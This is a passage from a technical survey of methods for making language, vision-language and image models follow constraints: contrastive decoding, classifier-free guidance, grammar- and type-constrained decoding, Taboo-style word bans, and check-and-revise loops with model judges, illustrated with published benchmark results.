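Instruction tuning cut the benefit of a fixed strength on swapped names from 25.6 points to 7.2, and the benefit of AdaCAD from 14.3 to 1.6. Goyal and colleagues also describe the gains from contrastive methods as limited, especially in tuned models. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tuned models already read a correct document faithfully, which leaves little to improve.

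Their own comparison supports this. They first found out what each model knew, then built 400 questions for each of three situations. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. Each cell below gives the figure for Llama3-8B before instruction tuning, then the figure after it. "Correct" always means factually correct, so in the middle column a model that followed the document was marked wrong.

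| Method | Document right, memory wrong | Document wrong, memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 59.5% / 92.5% | 4.5% / 0.8% | 64.8% / 89.8% |
| Context-aware decoding | 21.8% / 60.8% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 21.3% / 53.3% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% / 91.8% | 3.3% / 0.3% | 48.5% / 88.5% |
| Adaptive regime routing | 75.0% / 86.8% | 33.3% / 24.5% | 76.8% / 89.0% |

Context-aware decoding did badly even in the first column, the situation it was designed for, mainly because of faults in how the models wrote their answers rather than which source they relied on. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" but then kept copying from the document, so the answer failed the exact-match test. Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop too soon, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or fragments of web pages.

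The formula explains the last of these, because dividing by a tiny prior probability can make a negligible token likely. A junk token added to the two-token example might have a probability of one in a million without the constraint and one in a thousand with it. Its weight at *a* = 1 would then be 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1, a third of the total.

Exact matching makes the method look worse than it is, since a correct but wordy answer scores zero. It also affects comparisons between tuned and untuned models. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B averaged below 3% with every method because it answered in full sentences. But Wang and colleagues found a 30-point gain for untuned Llama3-8B on the swapped names, so the damage evidently depends on the passages, prompts and scoring.

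Jiang and colleagues' method, adaptive regime routing, can also weaken the document's influence. It amplifies the difference when the document raises the model's confidence in its top token, and otherwise moves the prediction back towards the prior. This suits questions about the world, but if the user had stipulated the facts, the higher scores in the middle column would count as overrides. The method relies on confidence as a rough guide to truth. In the tuned Llama2-13B, it lowered the score by 17.8 points on questions where the document was right.

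### Visual contrastive decoding

For a vision-language model, the constraint is a picture instead of a document. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the second prediction from a copy of the picture covered in random noise. When the picture showed a black banana, adding more noise made "yellow" and "green" more probable and "black" less probable. Subtracting the noisy prediction should therefore remove some of the prior and leave what comes from the picture.

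To keep out junk tokens, they added a plausibility cut-off, which removes every token whose probability, given the clear picture, is less than a tenth of the top token's. The junk token in the earlier example would fall well below this cut-off. They reported gains of up to 7.4 points over random sampling on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. However, the cut-off alone makes random sampling more like greedy decoding.

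Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding throughout. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on one part of POPE but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another. Half of the correct answers in each part are "yes", and the change made the model say "yes" more often in both. This helped in the first part, where the model had said "yes" only 39.2% of the time, and hurt in the second, where it had already said it 54.0% of the time. The model had mostly answered "no" to the noisy pictures, so subtracting that answer pushed it towards "yes". Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible produced similar gains.

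*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to newer models and to free-form descriptions of 500 photographs. The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the photograph, so lower is better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
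| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Random sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best in all three models, and using the cut-off without the contrast worked better than the full method. For LLaVA, replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size reduced the error rate from 57.2% to 51.4%.

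The subtraction seems to fail because information that is in both predictions largely cancels. A linear probe could often still detect whether the object was present from the model's internal values for the noisy picture. Among 257 questions that LLaVA wrongly answered "yes", the contrast pushed it further towards "yes" in 96.5%.

These are strong reasons to doubt the reported gains on ordinary photographs, but they don't settle whether the method would help with a five-legged dog, where noise might hide the extra leg while leaving the dog recognisable. The choice of distortion also seems to matter. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested shrinking and editing the pictures instead of adding noise, and the effects varied a lot between models and benchmarks.

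Amplifying one constraint can also cancel another. Suppose the prompt allows a model to decline to answer when a picture is unclear. The model is more likely to decline when given the noisy copy, so subtracting that prediction makes it less likely to decline even when it should. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) identified this problem and proposed a method that preserves the instruction's effect on the original picture and adjusts the visual contrast separately. The method worked across nine models, but not where a model had failed to follow the instruction to begin with.

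### Guidance in image generators

Classifier-free guidance has been used far more widely than its counterparts in text. During training, developers randomly replace some prompts with empty ones, so a single network learns to predict both with and without the prompt. Raising w then makes pictures fit the prompt better but also makes them more alike. In the terms used for text, guidance raises each picture's fit to the prompt to a higher power, which favors pictures that clearly match the prompt over less obvious matches. A prompt for a dog therefore yields more clear, typical dogs and fewer odd angles or half-hidden animals.

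Very high scales also make pictures look unnatural, with oversaturated colours and overly harsh contrasts. Amplification pushes the noise prediction beyond both of the network's original predictions, into a range that training may not have covered. For a user who wants variety or realism, the best scale may be well below the one that satisfies the prompt most often.

This trade-off matters for unusual requests. Guidance against an empty prompt strengthens the whole prompt, so for "a five-legged dog" it strengthens "dog", which the generator would follow anyway, as well as "five-legged". If the generator treats a fifth leg as a sign that the animal isn't a dog, the two parts conflict. Using "a dog" in place of the empty prompt would isolate "five-legged", but this would help only if the generator already responded to that word. *PromptCD* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by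 contrasting a prompt for the desired behaviour with one for its opposite.

The same issue arises with a layout if both predictions include the boxes and only one includes the text, because a higher guidance scale then strengthens the text but not the boxes. This could be one reason objects in *TOGBench* became harder to detect when guidance was turned up, but easier to detect when the layout tokens were given more attention.

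Newer methods try to keep the benefit of guidance while losing less variety. Some change the guidance scale during denoising. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) instead adds a processing step after generation to make the results more faithful. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) replaces guidance. In its illustrations, ordinary guidance removed outliers but bunched the samples in the centre of the data, whereas the new method covered the data better and still produced fewer outliers than a model with no guidance. Better coverage should allow more unusual pictures, but it doesn't show that the generator will obey a prompt that asks for one.

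### Computing cost and alternatives

Making two predictions takes roughly twice as much computation as making one, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes for context-aware decoding. If the document is long, the prediction made without it takes somewhat less computation because the prompt is shorter. Guidance likewise doubles the computation at each denoising step unless the developer has trained the model to do without it. The method in *Lost in Contrast* needs predictions under three conditions. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a faster version of contrastive decoding that uses a smaller model's predictions.

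Contrastive decoding needs the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. This lack of access is often a bigger obstacle than the extra computation. The text experiments above used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about current frontier models, which already follow simple documents almost every time.

Another approach is to change the document instead. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) searched for a short text, containing no instruction, that would make a model answer from a passage when added to the end of it. In three families of instruction-tuned models, the added text reversed nearly all the cases where the model had not followed the passage. It beat the contrastive baseline in most settings and did about as well as activation steering. A single addition per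 model also worked on new passages and needed no access to the model during generation. The risk is that someone could use the same technique to make a model answer from a false document.

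## Enforcing the constraint and checking the result

Prompting, training and contrastive decoding make violations rarer but can't rule them out. Constrained decoding prevents violations of a formal rule by removing every token that would break it before the model picks one. The alternative is to let the model finish, check the result, and repair or replace it if it breaks the constraint. Constrained decoding needs a rule that a program can apply to an unfinished output, such as the syntax of a data format. No such rule exists for a picture of a five-legged dog, so image generators mostly have to rely on checking. Drawing one region at a time is a partial exception, because an object can't spill over a border if nothing outside the border can change.

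### Constrained decoding step by step

Suppose a company wants a model to label support tickets in JSON, a structured text format. Each answer must have a field called "priority" with the value "low", "medium" or "high". A schema describes this kind of structure, and a grammar is a more general set of rules for building valid strings. Constrained decoding enforces both in the same way:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
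2. A parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
3. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. This is called masking.
4. The decoder picks one of the remaining tokens, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

If the model gives "urgent" a probability of 90%, "high" 8%, "medium" 1.5% and "low" 0.5%, masking removes "urgent" and raises "high" to 80%. In the odds formula, the leakage is then zero. But masking guarantees only what the schema describes. A schema can force a model to report the number of a dog's legs as a whole number, but that won't make it report five when it would otherwise report four.

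An ordinary compiler can't replace the parser because it checks only complete programs. It would reject `total = price *`, even though that is a valid start to a program. The method works with both greedy decoding and random sampling, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), but like contrastive decoding, it needs the probabilities of all the tokens.

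Masking can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that small models solving grade-school mathematics problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constrained decoding as with a simple prompt. An optimised prompt was faster and gave more answers that were both correct and in the right format.

### Enforcing types in code

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks types before a program runs. Only 6% of the compilation errors in the generated code were syntax errors. The rest were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that requires a string.

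In one program, CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number and `parseInt` takes a string. Without the constraint, it continued with `, 10)`, which is valid syntax but doesn't compile. The researchers' decoder tracks each variable's type and searches for operations that would produce the required type. It found `.toString()`, which turns a number into a string, so it blocked the comma, and CodeLlama wrote `.toString()` instead.

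Some of the errors that the decoder fixed look consistent with a learned prior. For example, when translating a Python program to TypeScript, Gemma 2 2B called `split()` without an argument, which Python allows but TypeScript does not. But the prompt included the Python program, so the model may have copied the call.

On two sets of short exercises, type constraints reduced the number of new programs that failed to compile by 74.8% and 56.0%. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have reduced it by 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. For Qwen2.5 32B, it went from 79.6% to 81.8% on one set and from 76.3% to 76.6% on the other. Generation took about 39% and 52% longer.

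These results depend on a favourable procedure. The prototype doesn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraints and used them only to regenerate the ones that failed. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same constraints to every program from the start, and the models did worse.

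| Model | Passed tests, unconstrained | Passed tests, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

The main cause is that the type checker rejects some valid programs. It rejected 982 of 4,231 programs by Gemma-2-2B that the real compiler had accepted. For example, TypeScript lets a function call another function that appears later in the file, but the type checker doesn't. In one exercise, a model that would normally have called `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards could not finish the name. It instead wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated the same tokens until it ran out of time, so enforcing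 valid code can reduce the number of programs that compile.

The result reverses when the rule is complete. TOML, a simple format for configuration files, has a grammar that a program can enforce in full. On TOML tasks, constrained decoding improved correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When Biagiola and colleagues removed features from the grammar, correctness fell by up to 97%. Until a checker covers the whole language, it seems better to let the model write freely and use constraints only when a program doesn't compile.

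A decoder that loads a library's new signatures could also block outdated calls, such as `resize(image, 200, 100)` after the function has changed to take the two dimensions as a pair. The TypeScript prototype doesn't support imports, so nobody can yet use it to test this.

### What masking distorts

Masking can distort the output even when the rule is complete. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 90% as the first token and token B 10%. Only 1% of the continuations it would write after A are valid, but all of those after B are. If we generated many outputs and discarded the invalid ones, the share of the remainder that began with A would be

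0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%

Step-by-step masking leaves A at 90% because both tokens can still lead to a valid output, and so neither is blocked. If the model picks A, it then has to finish with a continuation to which it assigns a very low probability.

The correct rule is

corrected probability of a token ∝ P(token) · V(token)

where V is the probability that the model's own continuation after that token would be valid. Like Bayes' rule, this multiplies a prior by a measure of fit. Masking uses a very coarse measure, because it treats V as 1 whenever it is above zero. The prior can therefore still determine the early tokens, even though the finished output never breaks the rule.

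As a result, enforcing one constraint can break another. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, which left 00000 as the only valid string. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers the same grammar with a model that favours no string over another. Each of the 17 valid strings should then appear one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

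Masking distorts the distribution most where the prior favours tokens that break the rule. If valid tokens have a total probability of Z at some step, masking changes the distribution by −log₂ Z bits (the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old). That is one bit if Z is 50% and about 6.6 bits if Z is 1%. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that these amounts add up over the output. Stating the rule in the prompt as well therefore helps if it raises the probability of valid tokens before masking.

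Grammar-aligned decoding tries to sample from the correct distribution. Computing V exactly is impractical because the model could continue in too many ways, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier attempts:

1. It sets V to 1 for every token that the grammar allows, so the first output is the same as with ordinary masking.
2. It goes back through that output from the last token to the first, and lowers its estimates of V to account for the probability the model had given to blocked tokens.
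3. It generates the next output with the new estimates, and repeats.

In the example with A and B, suppose the grammar blocks 99% of the probability immediately after A. A single attempt that starts with A lowers A's V to 0.01, so the next attempt starts with A only 8% of the time. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the attempts accumulate. But convergence can take many attempts with real grammars, and a user who wants only one output gets no improvement over masking.

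Another approach is to train the model with the mask in place so that it can learn which early choices lead to good outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this by rewarding complete outputs. Biagiola and colleagues also tried training, rewarding programs that their type checker accepted. This closed about half of the gap between constrained and unconstrained decoding for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Taboo: following the rule but missing the purpose

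In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of related words, and someone else has to guess it. For *Don't Say It!*, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote clues for 194 Italian cards. The researchers compared three ways to keep out the forbidden words:

- Prompting listed the words and told the model to avoid them and anything with the same root.
- Blocking masked the tokens that could form a forbidden word. A second version let the model write freely, but backtracked whenever it completed such a word.
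- Concept suppression worked on Gemma's internal values. A sparse autoencoder, which separates these values into many distinct features, supplied a direction for each forbidden word, and the researchers pushed the residual stream away from those directions. The prompt did not mention the forbidden words.

The table shows how many clues followed the rules. A clue failed if it contained a forbidden word, a related form or the answer itself.

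| Method | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of forbidden words | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking with backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Concept suppression | 55.7% | | |

Blocking removed almost all the forbidden words, but GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning still gave away the answer in 17.5% of its clues. The prompt did not include an instruction to avoid the answer, and the model also gave it away in 12.9% of clues when no words were forbidden, so blocking explains only part of the 17.5%. When reasoning was on, the share of such clues rose from 4.1% to 7.7% with blocking in advance and to 12.4% with backtracking.

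People guessed the word from 38.1% of the clues that models wrote with blocking, 31.0% of those written with concept suppression and 23.4% of those written with prompting. The researchers suggest that an instruction makes models vague and overcautious, whereas blocking forces them to find a more precise paraphrase. But these percentages are based on only about 63, 29 and 64 guesses, so the differences could be due to chance. Clues that gave away the answer may also have raised the percentage for blocking. The gap between models and people is much clearer. Other players guessed 85% of the words that people had described in carefully written clues, and 95% of those described spontaneously.

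With blocking, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear or light rain. The description is fluent and uses no forbidden word, but nobody could guess semolina from it. GPT-OSS-20B described a carpenter by explaining the craft of woodworking instead of the person who does it. The ban could also be too broad. One card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", so blocking in advance removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions. As a side effect of concept suppression, 45% of clues slipped into another language.

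Masking "Paris" in Rana's one-word task would likewise reduce violations to zero, but it wouldn't supply another correct answer.

### Checking and trying again

Checking a finished output can catch violations of constraints that a grammar can't express. A compiler finds type errors in a program, and tests show whether it behaves as intended. For images, an object detector can be used to check the picture against the requested layout, and a vision-language model can answer questions about the picture. A checker can also compare each claim in a summary with the source, which should reveal cases where the model has silently reversed a claim that conflicts with its learned priors.

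The check has to test the constraint itself. A program that calls a deprecated function may pass all its tests, so a developer who wants to avoid that function needs to search the code for its name.

The simplest response to a failed check is to try again, but how well this works depends on how failures are spread across prompts. In Rana's experiment, 44% of outputs violated the constraint for the most strongly expected words. If every prompt had that failure rate, five independent attempts would all fail 0.44⁵ ≈ 1.6% of the time. If half the prompts failed 88% of the time and the other half never failed, the average would still be 44%, but all five attempts would fail for 0.5 × 0.88⁵ ≈ 26% of prompts, and even 20 attempts would all fail for about 4%. Rana's prompts were probably closer to this uneven case, because the instruction tended either to work almost completely or to have little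 effect.

Repair can work better than a fresh attempt because the model can use the error message. Mündler and colleagues gave each model 292 programs that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's messages. After Gemma 2 2B tried once to repair them, 194 still failed. Adding type constraints reduced this to 103. For Qwen2.5 32B, the constraints reduced the number from 36 to 13.

Majdoub and colleagues found that the most common import error was importing a real component from the wrong location, often because the library had since moved it. Their system, which reduced GPT-5's library errors by 38.1%, compiles each program, installs missing packages and compares the imports and calls with current documentation. If it finds a mismatch, it reports where it is and how to fix it, and the model rewrites only the affected part.

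In the other four models tested, library errors fell by 41.8% to 54.6%. The rate of correct programs rose less, by 4% for GPT-5 and by up to 16% for the others. This measure is lenient because it counts a program as correct if it compiles, and Python will compile a call to a function that doesn't exist.

### An image system that revises its work

*Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GenRevisit, an image system that inspects and revises its pictures. It works from a list of the prompt's separate requirements, such as the number of cats or the colour of a teapot. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks each picture against every requirement. A planner, a further-trained copy of the same model, then decides whether to generate a new picture, edit an existing one, look up advice or stop. The system can make at most five pictures, including edits.

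The next table compares this system with single pictures from the same generator, Qwen-Image-2512, on the 800 prompts of the GenEval2 benchmark.

| GenEval2 score | Single picture | GenRevisit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 29.0 | 84.3 |
| Objects | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| Attributes | 65.2 | 97.2 |
| Positions | 58.1 | 92.5 |
| Counts | 66.9 | 90.3 |
| Verbs | 22.1 | 53.9 |

The overall score is a geometric mean, so one failure sharply lowers it. A picture that scores 95% on four requirements and 1% on a fifth gets 38% overall. GenRevisit needed only 2.62 pictures per prompt on average. Verbs remained the weakest category, perhaps for the same reason that generators have trouble drawing a ball chasing a dog.

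Most of this gain came from training the planner rather than from the loop alone. The overall score was 49.7 with an untrained planner and 81.5 after training on successful steps by GPT-5.5. The planner has to learn, among other things, which picture to edit, because an edit that fixes the colour of a teapot may also remove a cat. In a test on 200 unfinished tasks with two pictures left, choosing freely among all the earlier pictures gave an average score of 55.2, compared with 52.4 for always editing the best picture so far and 50.2 for always editing the latest.

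The GenEval2 score probably overstates the improvement, because the judge that guides the revisions uses the same scoring as the benchmark. When the researchers rescored the final pictures with the official evaluator, the average was nearly the same. GenRevisit submits the picture its judge rates highest, so if the judge overrates a bad picture, GenRevisit can submit that picture and get a good score for it. Results on two benchmarks with different scoring suggest that much of the gain is real. GenRevisit scored 98.4 on GenEval, where the generator alone scored 74.0, and 89.3 on GenEval++.

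### When the judge shares the prior

More attempts can't make up for a judge that accepts bad outputs. Suppose 44% of outputs violate the constraint, and the judge accepts every good output but also 30% of the bad ones. The share of accepted outputs that still violate the constraint is

0.44 × 0.30 / (0.44 × 0.30 + 0.56) ≈ 19%

however many attempts the system makes. For prompts that fail 88% of the time, the share is 69%. The same judge is therefore much less useful where the prior is strong.

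The 30% figure is invented, but real judges also make many mistakes. Hayes and colleagues tested judges on prompts that some image generators satisfied and others did not. Their own system gives a vision-language model a neutral question, such as how many dogs are in the picture, and a language model compares the reply with the prompt. Its verdicts on whether a picture had failed matched people's 67.4% of the time. The figure was 57.7% for VQAScore, an earlier method in which the judge is given the prompt and asked whether the picture matches it. Judges given the prompt were more likely to report that the picture matched it. They also often missed distorted human bodies, or explained them as optical illusions. Judges can still be useful, because they generally failed less often than the generators on the same kinds of problem.

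A neutral question doesn't help if the judge has the same prior as the generator. Vision-language models often report four legs on a dog that has five, so a judge may reject the few correct pictures. If the generator succeeds on 20% of attempts and the judge accepts half of the successes, five attempts produce an accepted picture 41% of the time, compared with 67% for a perfect judge. Asking whether the dog has five legs instead risks accepting a normal dog.

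If a summary silently corrects a false claim in its source, a judge model with the same prior as the summarizer may miss the violation. A judge from another developer may help, but models trained on similar text and pictures probably share many priors. A compiler or a search for a forbidden word doesn't have these priors, but it can't check a summary's meaning or count the legs of a dog in a picture.
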